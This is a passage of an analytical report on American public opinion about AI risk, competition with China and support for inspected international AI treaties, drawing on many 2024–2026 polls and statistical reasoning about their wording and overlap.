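Only 12% of Americans in Pew's survey considered the United States more advanced than China in AI, while 36% considered China more advanced, 18% thought the two about equal and a third were unsure. Seven months earlier, TechNet's poll of voters had found that 48% thought the United States was ahead. Some of the half of Pew's respondents who called the countries equal or were unsure might have named the United States if pressed. Still, most Americans who hear a politician warn that restraint would throw away their country's lead aren't confident that it has one.

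Americans' attitudes to China itself have become warmer. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports the annual survey of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy research organisation, from 10–21 July 2026. When asked to choose, 57% of respondents said the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China, and 40% said it should actively limit the growth of China's power.

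The Council also asked people to rate their feelings toward China from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). The average was 39, up from 26 in 2024. Ratings rose among Democrats (from 29 to 45), independents (27 to 42) and Republicans (20 to 31). The share who considered China's territorial ambitions a critical threat fell from 52% in 2022 to 41%. Most Americans still feel cool toward China, and Kafura notes that support for cooperation remains below its level in the 2010s.

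Among Republicans, 63% of those who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement favoured limiting China's power, while 57% of the others favoured cooperation. MAGA supporters make up 61% of Republicans in the survey, so at most about 45% of all Republicans chose cooperation. Among Democrats, 72% of liberals and 64% of moderates and conservatives did. The MAGA position is a little surprising, because Trump himself had moved toward engagement since meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May.

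A smaller poll in February had already found fairly mild views. AP-NORC (2026) asked 544 adults to describe China's relationship with the United States. The two countries were close allies according to 5%, friendly but not close according to 18%, and neither friends nor enemies according to 44%. That leaves at most about a third who called China an enemy, compared with 41% for Russia. In December, researchers from Brookings and the Chicago Council examined whether public attitudes have followed Washington's focus on competition over the past decade, in Brookings' *How do Americans see China?* (2026). The July figures suggest that the public has lately been moving away from that focus.

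General warmth toward China is only loosely connected with support for limits on AI. Someone who wants friendly trade might still want America to win in AI, while someone who wants to limit China's power might see an AI agreement as a way to do that. The Chicago Council's 57% is best read as evidence that hostility toward China would not, by itself, keep most Americans from considering a deal.

### When safety could cost the lead

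Two polls in 2026 asked people to weigh caution directly against falling behind, and their results seem to conflict. In April, Change Research found that most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's September finding that Americans are "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity.

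Wording is probably the main reason the two polls differ. Change Research asked about stricter rules, which might mean tests, audits or protection of personal data. A voter can support all of these and doubt that they would make America lose its lead, despite the warning in the question. Politico asked about slowing down, and it is much harder to imagine America slowing down without losing some of its lead.

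Answers also depend on whether the question says that caution could mean falling behind. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports another result from Quinnipiac's September poll, that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. That question named no rival, and several countries can be at the forefront at once. The Fox News poll of December 2025 did name China, but its option for careful development didn't say that America would fall behind, and 80% chose it. Naming China seems to change the answers less than telling people that caution could mean losing to it.

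The samples also differ, but that makes the gap harder to explain. Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters, while Politico's poll covered all adults. Registered voters are older on average, and Pew found older people much keener on American leadership. Based on the samples alone, Change Research should have found less support than Politico for rules that might lose the US its lead.

Events in the five months between the polls could have raised or lowered support for slowing down. September's warnings gave people more reason to slow down, but they also drew new attention to Trump's objection that China would benefit. That objection was not new. Swartz notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks had all argued that regulation could make America lose its lead, and Change Research wrote its April question to test that argument. Quinnipiac's 81%, published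 two weeks after Politico's results, also makes it unlikely that the public had turned against caution.

In Politico's poll, more people saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity than accepted slowing down if it might mean falling behind. Some Americans must therefore see that risk and still not accept such a slowdown. Some of them may think that China would carry on if America slowed down alone, leaving the danger in place, and they might support an agreement that bound both countries. Others may fear China more than AI.

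### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans differ less over whether AI is dangerous than over the pace of its development and the importance of staying ahead of China. The table compares the two parties where the pollster did. Politico's figures are instead for people who voted for Kamala Harris or Trump in 2024, and those from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* are for liberals and conservatives.

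| Opinion | Democrats, Harris voters or liberals | Republicans, Trump voters or conservatives | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| US leadership extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% | 20 |

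AP-NORC (2026) reported margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, so the 22-point gap between them over pace is far too large to be due to chance. Even so, a majority of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump voters leaned slightly toward a pause, by 44% to 40%, although the president opposed a slowdown. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

The ideological gap in fear of extinction is recent. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By 2026, the liberal share had risen by 19 points, while the conservative share had hardly changed. Some of the rise could come from changes in who identifies as liberal, but those changes would have to be very large to explain all of it, so many liberals have probably become more afraid.

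Democrats and Republicans differ little on keeping AI under human control. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to that goal, to protecting workers and to promoting innovation, though the parties diverged over the environment and competition with other countries. The AI Policy Institute also calls partisan differences "negligible" in its June poll, in which majorities in both parties wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down. Almost anyone can agree to that condition, including people who want America to build such systems first.

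Republicans may be less willing to accept caution when it benefits China. In March 2025, Change Research found that majorities in every party supported stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. For its April 2026 question, which mentioned China, Swartz reports only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. If Republican support fell from a majority to a plurality, mentioning China may have reduced it, but the two questions also differed in other ways.

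Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 67% disapproved.

Americans are divided more sharply by age than by party on how important it is for the US to lead in AI. Pew found that 26% of people aged 18 to 29 thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 37% of those aged 30 to 49, 51% of those aged 50 to 64 and 56% of those 65 or older. Among the youngest group, 36% considered it not too important or not important at all. AP-NORC found that younger people were also more worried about AI's pace, and Gallup found that their opinion of AI had fallen more than that of any other age group.

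Young adults lean toward slowing AI and away from seeking national leadership in it. A single survey can't show whether they will keep these views as they age. If they do, the rivalry view will lose ground as they replace older voters, but the balance could stay much as it is if people care more about national leadership as they get older.

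## American support for AI treaties when China does or does not join

Americans who want AI to slow down may not want a treaty with China, so questions about American companies alone can't show whether they would support one. To measure that support, a pollster has to tell respondents what China would do and how its compliance would be verified.

### A ladder of conditions

A pollster can first ask about restraint by the United States alone and then add conditions one at a time. The endings below do this for the model questionnaire's question about a five-year US ban on more powerful AI systems. Each ending after the first keeps the earlier conditions.

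1. The US acts alone: "...if China did not adopt the same ban?"
2. China acts too: "...if China adopted the same ban?"
3. Inspectors verify compliance: "...and inspectors could check data centres in both countries?"
4. Violators pay a penalty: "...and a country that broke the ban lost access to advanced computer chips?"
5. Americans suspect China of cheating: "...but US intelligence agencies suspected that China was secretly breaking it?"

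The differences between the answers matter more than any single answer. A jump in support when China joins would mean that some Americans' support depends on China's participation. A steep drop at the last ending would mean that a treaty could be popular when signed but lose public support after one leaked intelligence report. Inspections and penalties could also lower support, since inspectors would enter American data centres too and the United States might be penalised.

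The phrase "inspectors could check" stands for a complicated process. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes that process under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US-China pause in frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. Each country would still have an incentive to advance in secret, and doing so would take less and less time because computing power would keep growing even while both sides obeyed. In the paper's calculation, the time a trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.74 months two years later. Survey respondents probably think only about whether inspectors would catch cheating, but in a real pause inspectors would also have to catch it soon enough.

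### What polls have asked about each condition

A search found no AI polls that vary whether China complies while keeping the rest of the question the same. The closest evidence comes from separate, differently worded polls that each cover one or two of the conditions.

Several pollsters have asked about restraint that could give China the lead, with mixed results. Swartz reported that most voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China could take the lead as a result. But an undated survey by Public First, the London firm that later polled for Politico, leaned the other way. It asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if countries like China took the lead, and 43% chose the frontier while 35% chose responsible development. Politico's September 2026 poll found the public split, and according to the passage that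 Goddard quotes, Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Caution may have done worst in the Public First poll because "staying at the frontier" appeals even to people who never think about China.

The AI Policy Institute found that 55% of respondents favoured coordinating safety standards with allies without China. Support was 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans, a gap well within sampling error for a poll with about 340 Republicans. In the same poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI from adversaries. Republicans, at least, seem more willing to restrain China's AI than to coordinate limits on American AI.

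TIME reported on an earlier poll by the institute, from June 2024, in which 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option comes close to the fourth condition because somebody enforces the limits, but the enforcer is one of the competitors, and the option assumes that the United States is ahead.

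### The Maryland treaty on autonomous weapons

The best recent evidence on a treaty with inspections concerns weapons. In July and August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 adults on lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on a target without a human decision. The proposed treaty would ban these weapons. AI could still locate a target and lock the weapon onto it, but only a person could give the order to fire. Member countries would disclose how their weapons used AI and admit inspectors from a United Nations agency, which would enforce the ban. Countries outside the treaty would come under pressure to adopt the ban too.

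Respondents judged two arguments on each side before giving their verdict.

| Side | Argument | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For | Weapons that act on their own are too risky and could kill thousands of civilians | 81% |
| For | Existing law is not enough, because nobody knows how these weapons would perform in war | 74% |
| Against | AI weapons would be more accurate and protect soldiers, and countries that refuse to sign or cheat would gain an advantage | 60% |
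| Against | Existing treaties already prohibit weapons that kill indiscriminately | 64% |

In the end, 74% favoured the treaty and 26% opposed it. At least a third of respondents must therefore have found the argument about countries cheating or not signing convincing and supported the treaty anyway. That is encouraging for supporters of such treaties, but it is a weak test of how people react to cheating. The argument also covered accuracy, soldiers' safety and human oversight, so it is unclear which part convinced people, and only 22% found it very convincing.

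Some supporters were lukewarm. Respondents also rated the treaty from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". 66% rated it above 5, so at least 8 of the 74 percentage points of support came from people who considered it just tolerable or worse.

The Maryland researchers had asked about the same treaty in 2024, and the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support fell from 81% to 74%. It fell from 85% to 77% among Democrats and from 78% to 63% among independents, but hardly moved among Republicans (77% to 75%). Part of the overall fall may reflect who took the survey, since the earlier sample consisted of registered voters and the later one of all adults. Many adults who aren't registered to vote are probably independents.

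The study shows that most Americans, in both parties, will accept foreign inspection of their own country's weapons after hearing the case against it. They accepted this even though the US government opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and was developing them. The 74% does not imply support for limits on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), because the weapons treaty would affect civilians very little. No company would have to stop training a model, and armies could keep nearly every other use of AI. A pause on frontier AI would delay new medicines and products, and might cost investors a great deal of money.

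Cheating could also bring a bigger advantage in frontier AI than in autonomous weapons. A country that secretly kept some autonomous weapons would have an edge in a war, but one that secretly built far more capable AI during a pause might gain an edge in almost everything, and its rivals might never catch up. People who accept the risk of cheating on weapons therefore might not accept it on frontier AI.

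Even on weapons, Americans' views depend on what other countries do. In the Gallup survey described earlier, support for American development of autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% when people were asked to suppose that other nations had already developed them. If Gallup and the Maryland researchers both measured the same public accurately, at least 27% of Americans want a treaty against these weapons and would also want their country to build them if others already had. These views are compatible because support for building the weapons can depend on whether other countries have them, and each poll measured only part of that conditional support.

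### The closest question on frontier AI

Of all pollsters' questions about treaties, the Program for Public Consultation's come closest to addressing frontier AI. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it surveyed 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 and asked roughly two thirds of them about a treaty on "large-scale AI programs". Member countries would agree on rules to ensure that humans could always shut these systems down, that hackers couldn't easily take them over and that they caused no major unintended harm. An international agency would inspect large AI projects. Some 77% were in favour, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

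The argument in favour was the shared-threat view that an AI problem in one country could easily become a problem for all countries, so no country could prevent it alone. It convinced 85% of respondents. The only argument against, which concerned sovereignty, was that a global agency would gain sweeping authority to enter private businesses and inspect their property, and 58% found this convincing.

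Respondents weren't told that a rival might sign the treaty and then cheat, which is almost certainly the first objection an American president would hear. They also weren't asked to give up much, because the treaty would regulate powerful AI without capping or pausing it. Someone who wants America to win the race could still support a shutdown switch in every country's systems. The 77% is therefore good evidence of support for common, inspected safety rules in early 2024, but only modest evidence of support for mutual restraint. It is also nearly three years old, and both AI and relations with China have changed a great deal since.

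### A poll on trusting the Chinese Communist Party

The conservative America's New Majority Project asked Americans whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements limiting AI development, a question the Maryland survey did not cover. In its poll, published between 2022 and July 2024, 74% did not trust the party to comply, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. Distrust was higher among Republicans (82%) than among Democrats (66%), but it was the majority view in both groups.

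The poll's published summary names no sponsor besides the Project and gives neither field dates nor a sample size, so its figures are best treated as rough. The question named the party but did not mention inspectors, so a respondent who expected China to comply only if monitored would have had to answer that they did not trust it. Feelings toward China have also warmed since then, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, and distrust of Chinese promises may have eased too. Warmer feelings don't require much trust, though. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*, reports a May 2026 poll in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but wanted a strong trading relationship with it.

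The Project also asked respondents twice about the pace of AI development. At first, 19% preferred policies that allow rapid development in the United States and 66% preferred policies that limit it. After respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, 33% preferred rapid development and 50% preferred limits. The Project attributes the shift to the Chinese threat. It may well be right, but a 14-point change between two answers from the same people is weak evidence of what caused it.

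People who are asked the same question twice within minutes, with talk of China in between, can easily guess that the pollster expects China to matter. Some will change their answer to fit that expectation, while others may repeat their first answer to appear consistent, which would hide a real change of mind. Inattention alone can also shift the results. If one respondent in five had stopped paying attention and picked one of the two policies at random the second time, and these people had initially held the same mix of views as everyone else, support for rapid development would have risen from 19% to about 25% without anyone changing their mind.

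A control group would solve most of this. A random half of the sample would answer the pace question, then some questions about an unrelated subject, then the pace question again. Suppose support for rapid development in this group rose from 19% to 27%. The treatment effect of the China questions would then be (33 − 19) − (27 − 19), or 6 points, less than half of the apparent change. If the control group's support had not changed, the effect would be the full 14 points. Without a control group, readers cannot tell which of these results is right. A simpler design would be to ask everyone about pace once, after the China questions for a random half and before them for the other, so that nobody has an earlier answer to defend or revise.

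The Project found this shift after asking people to think about China winning while America limited itself. It did not ask whether they would accept limits that China shared, so its result can't show that voters would turn against a joint pause.

### From trust to support, with invented numbers

Distrust matters to a treaty only through what people would want if China did cheat. A made-up example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose 75% of Americans would support a treaty if they were sure China would comply, and 30% would support it if they were sure China would cheat. Suppose also that Americans see a 25% chance of compliance. The simplest estimate of support is an average weighted by that chance:

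0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 30% = 41.25%

About 41% of the public would then support a treaty that three quarters would welcome in principle. Each 10-point rise in the perceived chance of compliance adds 4.5 points of support, so the treaty would win a majority once that chance passed about 44%. If inspectors raised it to 60%, support would reach 57%. Measuring only support in principle would badly overstate the treaty's prospects, and measuring only distrust would understate them.

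The 41% average depends on an assumption about individuals. If everyone who would support the treaty despite Chinese cheating would also support it if China complied, the invented public has three groups: 30% who support it either way, 25% who oppose it either way, and 45% whose answer depends on China. The average is right if a quarter of that last group feel sure that China will comply and the rest feel sure that it won't. But they might all think that compliance has a 25% chance. Support then depends on how much risk they will accept. It is 30% if they all need at least an even chance of compliance, and 75% if one chance in five is enough for them.

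This is why the Project's 74% can't simply be put into the formula. It is the share of people who distrust the party, and it doesn't measure how likely each of them thinks cheating is. Someone who sees a 40% chance of compliance might well say they don't trust China to comply, but might still think the risk worth taking.

### How distrust and support can coexist

By mid-2024, one survey had found that 77% of voters supported an AI treaty with inspections, and another had found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement. If both results were accurate for the same population, at least 51% held both views. The surveys were close enough in time that a shift in opinion probably doesn't explain the results. Many Americans therefore probably wanted an AI treaty but expected China to break one.

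Respondents to the Maryland survey may not have been thinking of China when they endorsed the treaty. The questions referred to "member nations" without naming China, so a respondent could have pictured the United States signing with Britain and Japan, or vaguely with the whole world. If so, naming China should reduce support. The AI Policy Institute's question described China as continuing without restrictions, and support was only 55%. But 19% took neither side in that poll, while the Maryland survey had almost no undecided respondents. Among people who took a side, support in the institute's poll was 68%, 9 points below Maryland's 77%. That gap is compatible with this explanation, but the two polls differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

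Inspections might also make trust unnecessary. If so, adding them should raise support most among people who distrust China, because they have the most to gain from inspectors. Every version of the Maryland treaties included inspections, so we can't tell from the surveys how much support would have fallen without them. There is some evidence that inspections also reduce support, because the sovereignty argument that convinced 58% was an argument against inspectors. It convinced more Republicans (62%) than Democrats (54%), and Republicans also distrusted China more, so the voters with the most reason to want inspectors may like them least.

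Others may want the treaty whether or not China obeys it. An American ban on autonomous weapons would protect civilians from malfunctioning American weapons whatever China did, and a shutdown switch in an American system has some value even if Chinese systems lack one. In the Gallup survey, 32% still opposed American autonomous weapons when asked to suppose that other countries had them first. That is a fairly large group, but it is too small to account for treaty majorities of 74% or 77% by itself.

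Americans also seem to regard bargaining with governments they distrust as normal. In May 2026, American Compass, a conservative think tank, classed 39% of Americans as "China Hawks", who see China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports to China. Even among them, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal for closer economic cooperation, while 24% wanted a hard line. A June 2025 poll by the Committee of 100, a civic group, also found broad support for greater cooperation on diplomatic issues, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). These results help explain why people support negotiating with governments they distrust. They are weaker evidence about support for a pause on AI, because a country usually breaks a trade deal in public and the other side can restore its tariffs, whereas secret AI development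 might do its damage before anybody noticed.

In RAND's survey, worry about a Chinese lead did not discourage people from choosing a multinational partnership to run advanced AI. Sargent and colleagues also found that people who cared more about American leadership were somewhat more likely to choose such a partnership over "none of the above", with about 18% higher odds for each extra point of importance they gave to leadership. But a partnership could consist entirely of allies, and worrying about a Chinese lead is different from expecting China to break its word. The most popular answer was "none of the above", which the researchers interpret as having no opinion or preferring not to answer.

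The missing name seems unlikely to explain the whole overlap, but it is the explanation that would most weaken the case for a popular mandate, and the easiest to test. A pollster could describe one treaty to 2,000 people, naming "China" for a random half and "other countries" for the rest, and separately mention inspectors to a random half. Respondents would rate the chance of compliance after giving their view of the treaty, so that the rating couldn't influence that view. If the missing name explains the high support, support should be lower in the versions that name China. If inspections replace trust, mentioning inspectors should raise support most in those same versions. The estimated effect of naming China would have the 4.4-point margin of error given earlier for groups of 1,000. The margin for the difference in the effect of inspectors between treaties that do and don't name China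 would be twice that, about 8.8 points, and a pollster would need 8,000 respondents to halve it.

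## Whether people who fear AI catastrophe are more hawkish toward China

People who fear AI catastrophe have the most reason to want an AI treaty with China. But their support could disappear once negotiations began if they are also unusually hawkish toward China, preferring pressure, military strength or containment to cooperation. If they are less hawkish than other people, their support is probably firmer than it appears in polls.

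### Why totals can't answer the question

Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveys found that Americans have lately become warier of AI and, as described earlier, warmer toward China. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that the share who think the risks of AI are not worth the benefits rose from 27% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. These trends don't establish that fear of AI has softened hostility to China, because the people who became warier of AI may not be the people who warmed to China.

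Two totals from the same survey also don't show how many people hold both views. In July 2026, 51% of Americans called AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests, and 41% said the same about China's territorial ambitions. The share who hold both views could be anywhere from 0%, because the totals add up to less than 100%, to 41%, the smaller total. It's possible that nobody who fears AI is alarmed by China's ambitions, or that 80% of those who fear AI are alarmed and nobody else is. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 21% of Americans would hold both.

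The bounds are narrower in RAND's survey because the totals are larger. In that survey, 78% gave high ratings (6 or more) to monitoring of advanced AI and 72% to American leadership, so between 50% and 72% gave high ratings to both. Concern about China leading the world in AI also got high ratings from 72%, so at least 22% gave high ratings to all three.

Even if 50% of people hold both views, holding one doesn't necessarily make the other more likely. At exactly 50%, 64% of the people who rated monitoring highly would also rate American leadership highly, compared with everyone in the rest of the sample, so supporters of monitoring would be the less competitive group. The two views are positively linked only if the overlap exceeds 56%, the share expected if they were unrelated (78% of 72%). The totals are even less informative about the strongest opinions. In the survey, 48% gave monitoring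 a 10 and 38% gave concern about China a 10, so anywhere from 0% to 38% of the sample could have given both a 10.

Researchers need individual-level data, which show how each person answered questions about both AI catastrophe and China. They can then calculate a correlation, which runs from −1 (people who fear AI more are always less hawkish) to 1 (they are always more hawkish).

### Three predictions

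The common-danger hypothesis predicts that people who fear AI catastrophe more will tend to be less hawkish toward China. Someone who expects an uncontrolled AI system to kill Americans and Chinese people alike has a reason to see the Chinese government as a possible partner, and less reason to care which country is ahead.

Fear of AI could instead make people more hawkish toward China, which would make the correlation positive. A dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of a government they distrust, so they might want to keep China from obtaining it.

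The two attitudes might also be largely unrelated. People may form their opinion of China from politics and the news, and their opinion of AI from using it at work. RAND leans toward this explanation. It found that people who knew more about AI were no more worried about a Chinese lead, and concluded from this that the worry comes from a broader sense of competition with China rather than from fear of AI. A 2018 experiment, covered in the next section, also found a near-zero correlation between competitive and cooperative answers about AI and China.

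A near-zero correlation could also arise if fear of uncontrolled AI makes some people less hawkish toward China while fear of Chinese AI makes a similar number more hawkish. A survey with a single question about danger would miss both effects.

### Whom people trust to run advanced AI

Sargent and colleagues did not publish the correlation between wanting AI monitored and worrying about a Chinese lead. But their regression on whom people would trust to run advanced AI, introduced earlier, shows how each attitude relates to a choice between national and international control. They offered respondents seven answers, including the US government, a multinational partnership and "none of the above".

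They used a multinomial logit, a type of regression for choices among several options that have no natural order. The method takes one option as the baseline and estimates how each attitude changes the odds of choosing another option instead. The baseline here is "none of the above". For any other option *j*, the model is:

ln(P_j / P_none) = a_j + b_j × monitoring + c_j × US leadership + d_j × concern about China + terms for age, income and sex

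P_j is the probability of choosing option *j*, and P_none is the probability of choosing "none of the above". Because the left side is a logarithm, rating the importance of monitoring five points higher multiplies the odds of choosing option *j* over "none of the above" by e^(5b). For a multinational partnership, b is 0.208, so the odds rise by a factor of about 2.8. For example, if 20 people who rate monitoring at 5 choose the partnership for every 40 who choose "none of the above", then about 57 otherwise similar people who rate it at 10 would choose the partnership for every 40 who choose "none of the above".

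The table gives the same calculation for all three attitudes. The last column divides the first by the second to compare the two kinds of control.

| Five more points of... | Multinational partnership over "none of the above" | US government over "none of the above" | Multinational partnership over US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | × 2.8 | × 1.7 | × 1.6 |
| Concern about Chinese leadership | × 0.8 (not significant) | × 2.0 | × 0.4 |
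| Importance of US leadership | × 2.2 | × 3.2 | × 0.7 |

The last column is the most informative because "none of the above", which the researchers interpret as no opinion, is an awkward baseline. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose every other answer, even a foreign government, probably because they were more likely to have an opinion.

People more concerned about China are not detectably more or less likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above" (coefficient −0.046). But a five-point increase in concern is associated with 60% lower odds of choosing the partnership over the US government. The published results don't include a margin of error for this second comparison, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

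Wanting monitoring is therefore associated with choosing a multinational partnership over the US government, while worrying about China is associated with the opposite choice, and the association with worry about China seems stronger. Someone who rates both at 10 has about a third lower odds of choosing the partnership than someone who rates both at 5 (the odds ratios, about 1.6 and 0.4, multiply to roughly 0.66 before rounding). Holding both views therefore doesn't necessarily mean favouring international control.

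Sargent and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that monitoring was associated with support for multinational governance even among people who see AI as a national competition. Their model can't test that properly because it estimates a single effect of monitoring for everyone. Testing whether the effect is weaker among people who worry about China would require an interaction term, which lets the effect of one attitude depend on the level of another.

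The regression also does not control for party. Democrats might be keener on both monitoring AI and international bodies, which would explain some of the link between the two. Wanting AI monitored is also a milder attitude than fearing catastrophe. The question gave the US government and non-profit organisations as examples of overseers, so someone worried about faulty medical advice could reasonably have answered 10.

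### Perceived risk and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured something closer to fear of catastrophe, as well as general hawkishness. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for the study between January and March 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Four statements measured perceived risk: that AI will cause mass unemployment, take away people's control over their lives, help parties manipulate voters and, if unchecked, threaten humanity's existence. Another four, such as that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's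 interests, measured hawkishness.

The researchers preregistered a prediction that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of military AI. They found the opposite. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support (95% interval 0.08 to 0.12), after controlling for the other attitudes, age, gender and education. This link is modest compared with the coefficients of 0.17 for hawkishness and 0.45 for perceived benefits. It was slightly stronger, at 0.15, for the system that kills without human intervention, which is surprising for people who worry about losing control of AI.

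Jungherr and colleagues suggest that this may stem from a security dilemma, in which states arm because they fear one another, and each state's weapons give the others more reason to arm. People who think AI is dangerous may expect other countries to use it in war, and so want their own army to have it. American opinion offers some support for this. In Gallup's 2025 survey, four in ten Americans thought foreign governments were very likely to carry out AI-enabled attacks within the next two decades, and another 44% thought it somewhat likely.

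The nine-country data don't suggest that China is the rival people have in mind, though. Trust in China had no clear link to support for military AI in any country, and the American coefficient was almost exactly zero. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military AI. Some Americans may still fear Chinese AI in particular, which the trust question did not cover.

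The researchers also suggest that a high risk score may partly reflect a belief that AI is important. Someone with that belief could see both great promise and great danger in AI, and think an army should use it for the same reason that it is dangerous. Researchers can't distinguish this explanation from a security dilemma by interviewing each person only once.

A habit of agreeing with any statement may also have contributed. All four risk statements describe dangers, so people with this habit would get high risk scores, and it could also raise their ratings of military AI. Another failed prediction makes this more plausible. The researchers expected people with confidence in the international order to be less supportive of military AI, but found a positive coefficient of 0.10, the same as for risk. Respondents had also expressed that confidence by agreeing with statements. The habit can't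 explain everything, because agreeing with statements that condemn autonomous weapons did not predict more support overall, though sincere dislike of those weapons might have cancelled out its effect.

The coefficient of 0.10 also compares people who see equal benefits in AI. But people who see more risk may see fewer benefits, and the coefficient on perceived benefits is more than four times as large, at 0.45. If each extra point of perceived risk came with 0.22 points less perceived benefit, the two would cancel out (0.10 − 0.22 × 0.45 ≈ 0), and people who fear AI would be no more supportive of military AI than anyone else.

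Because the model also holds hawkishness constant, it doesn't show whether people who see more risk are more hawkish. But the study's supplement reports a variance inflation factor of 1.18 for perceived risk, which limits how strongly the two can be correlated. The factor equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in perceived risk that the other predictors jointly explain, so R² is about 0.15. Hawkishness is one of those predictors and can't explain more than all of them together, so its correlation with perceived risk can't be much stronger than √0.15, or about 0.39, in either direction.

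That is an upper limit, and the actual correlation could be far weaker. Even so, people who see great risk in AI are clearly neither the same group as the hawks nor their opposites. Seeing great risk in AI is most likely also weakly linked to attitudes toward China, although general hawkishness is an imperfect guide to those attitudes.

### Party, age, sex and anxiety

A weak link between fear of AI catastrophe and hawkishness toward China is easy to misread because other traits can create or hide it. Researchers call a trait that affects both attitudes a confounder.

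Party is the most obvious possible confounder. El Baz and Bach found Democrats more likely than Republicans to call AI a critical threat. But the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Sound the Alarm over Corruption and Democratic Erosion* reports that in July 2025, 66% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats called China's development as a world power a critical threat. Even if fear of AI were unrelated to views of China within each party, people who fear AI would appear less hawkish toward China because they are disproportionately Democrats.

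Party differences alone could create a gap of about 4 points. This estimate assumes that the parties are equally large, that 61% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans fear AI (YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives), and that the two attitudes are unrelated within each party. Under these assumptions, 53% of those who fear AI would call China a critical threat, compared with 57% of everyone else. A gap of this size could mislead a researcher looking for a weak link between the attitudes, but it would not hide a strong one.

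Older studies had less of this problem. In 2018, the Council found that nearly equal shares of Republicans (42%) and Democrats (40%) called China's rise a critical threat.

Age probably affects this relationship in the same direction as party. A 2026 report by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that most younger Americans don't see China as a critical threat and favour friendly cooperation with it, and AP-NORC found that younger people are more worried about the pace of AI. But in the RAND regression, baby boomers and their elders had about 75% higher odds than Generation Z of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", so older people are not simply more nationalistic about AI.

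Differences between men and women may also make people who fear AI look less hawkish. A study by Clearer Thinking, which conducts online research on psychology and reasoning, found that women were slightly more concerned about AI than men, while RAND found that men placed more importance on American leadership.

Clearer Thinking's results suggest that none of these traits matters much. Its regression explained only 8% of the variation in concern about AI, and political alignment had no significant effect. The study covered 16 concerns, led by misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, so it may have missed party differences over larger dangers. Still, 8% corresponds to a correlation of 0.28 between concern and the traits combined. If the same traits explained as much as a quarter of the variation in hawkishness, a correlation of 0.5, the traits alone could create a correlation between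 concern and hawkishness of at most 0.28 × 0.5, or 0.14.

General anxiety could have the opposite effect. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which people with lower neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress) and less loneliness had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. If people who worry easily are also more afraid of China, surveys will show that fear of AI and hawkishness are correlated even when neither causes the other. Ordinary demographic questions don't detect this. Asking about unrelated dangers, such as terrorism or a global recession, would help, because someone who calls all of them critical threats is probably a worrier.

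### A regression that would settle the matter

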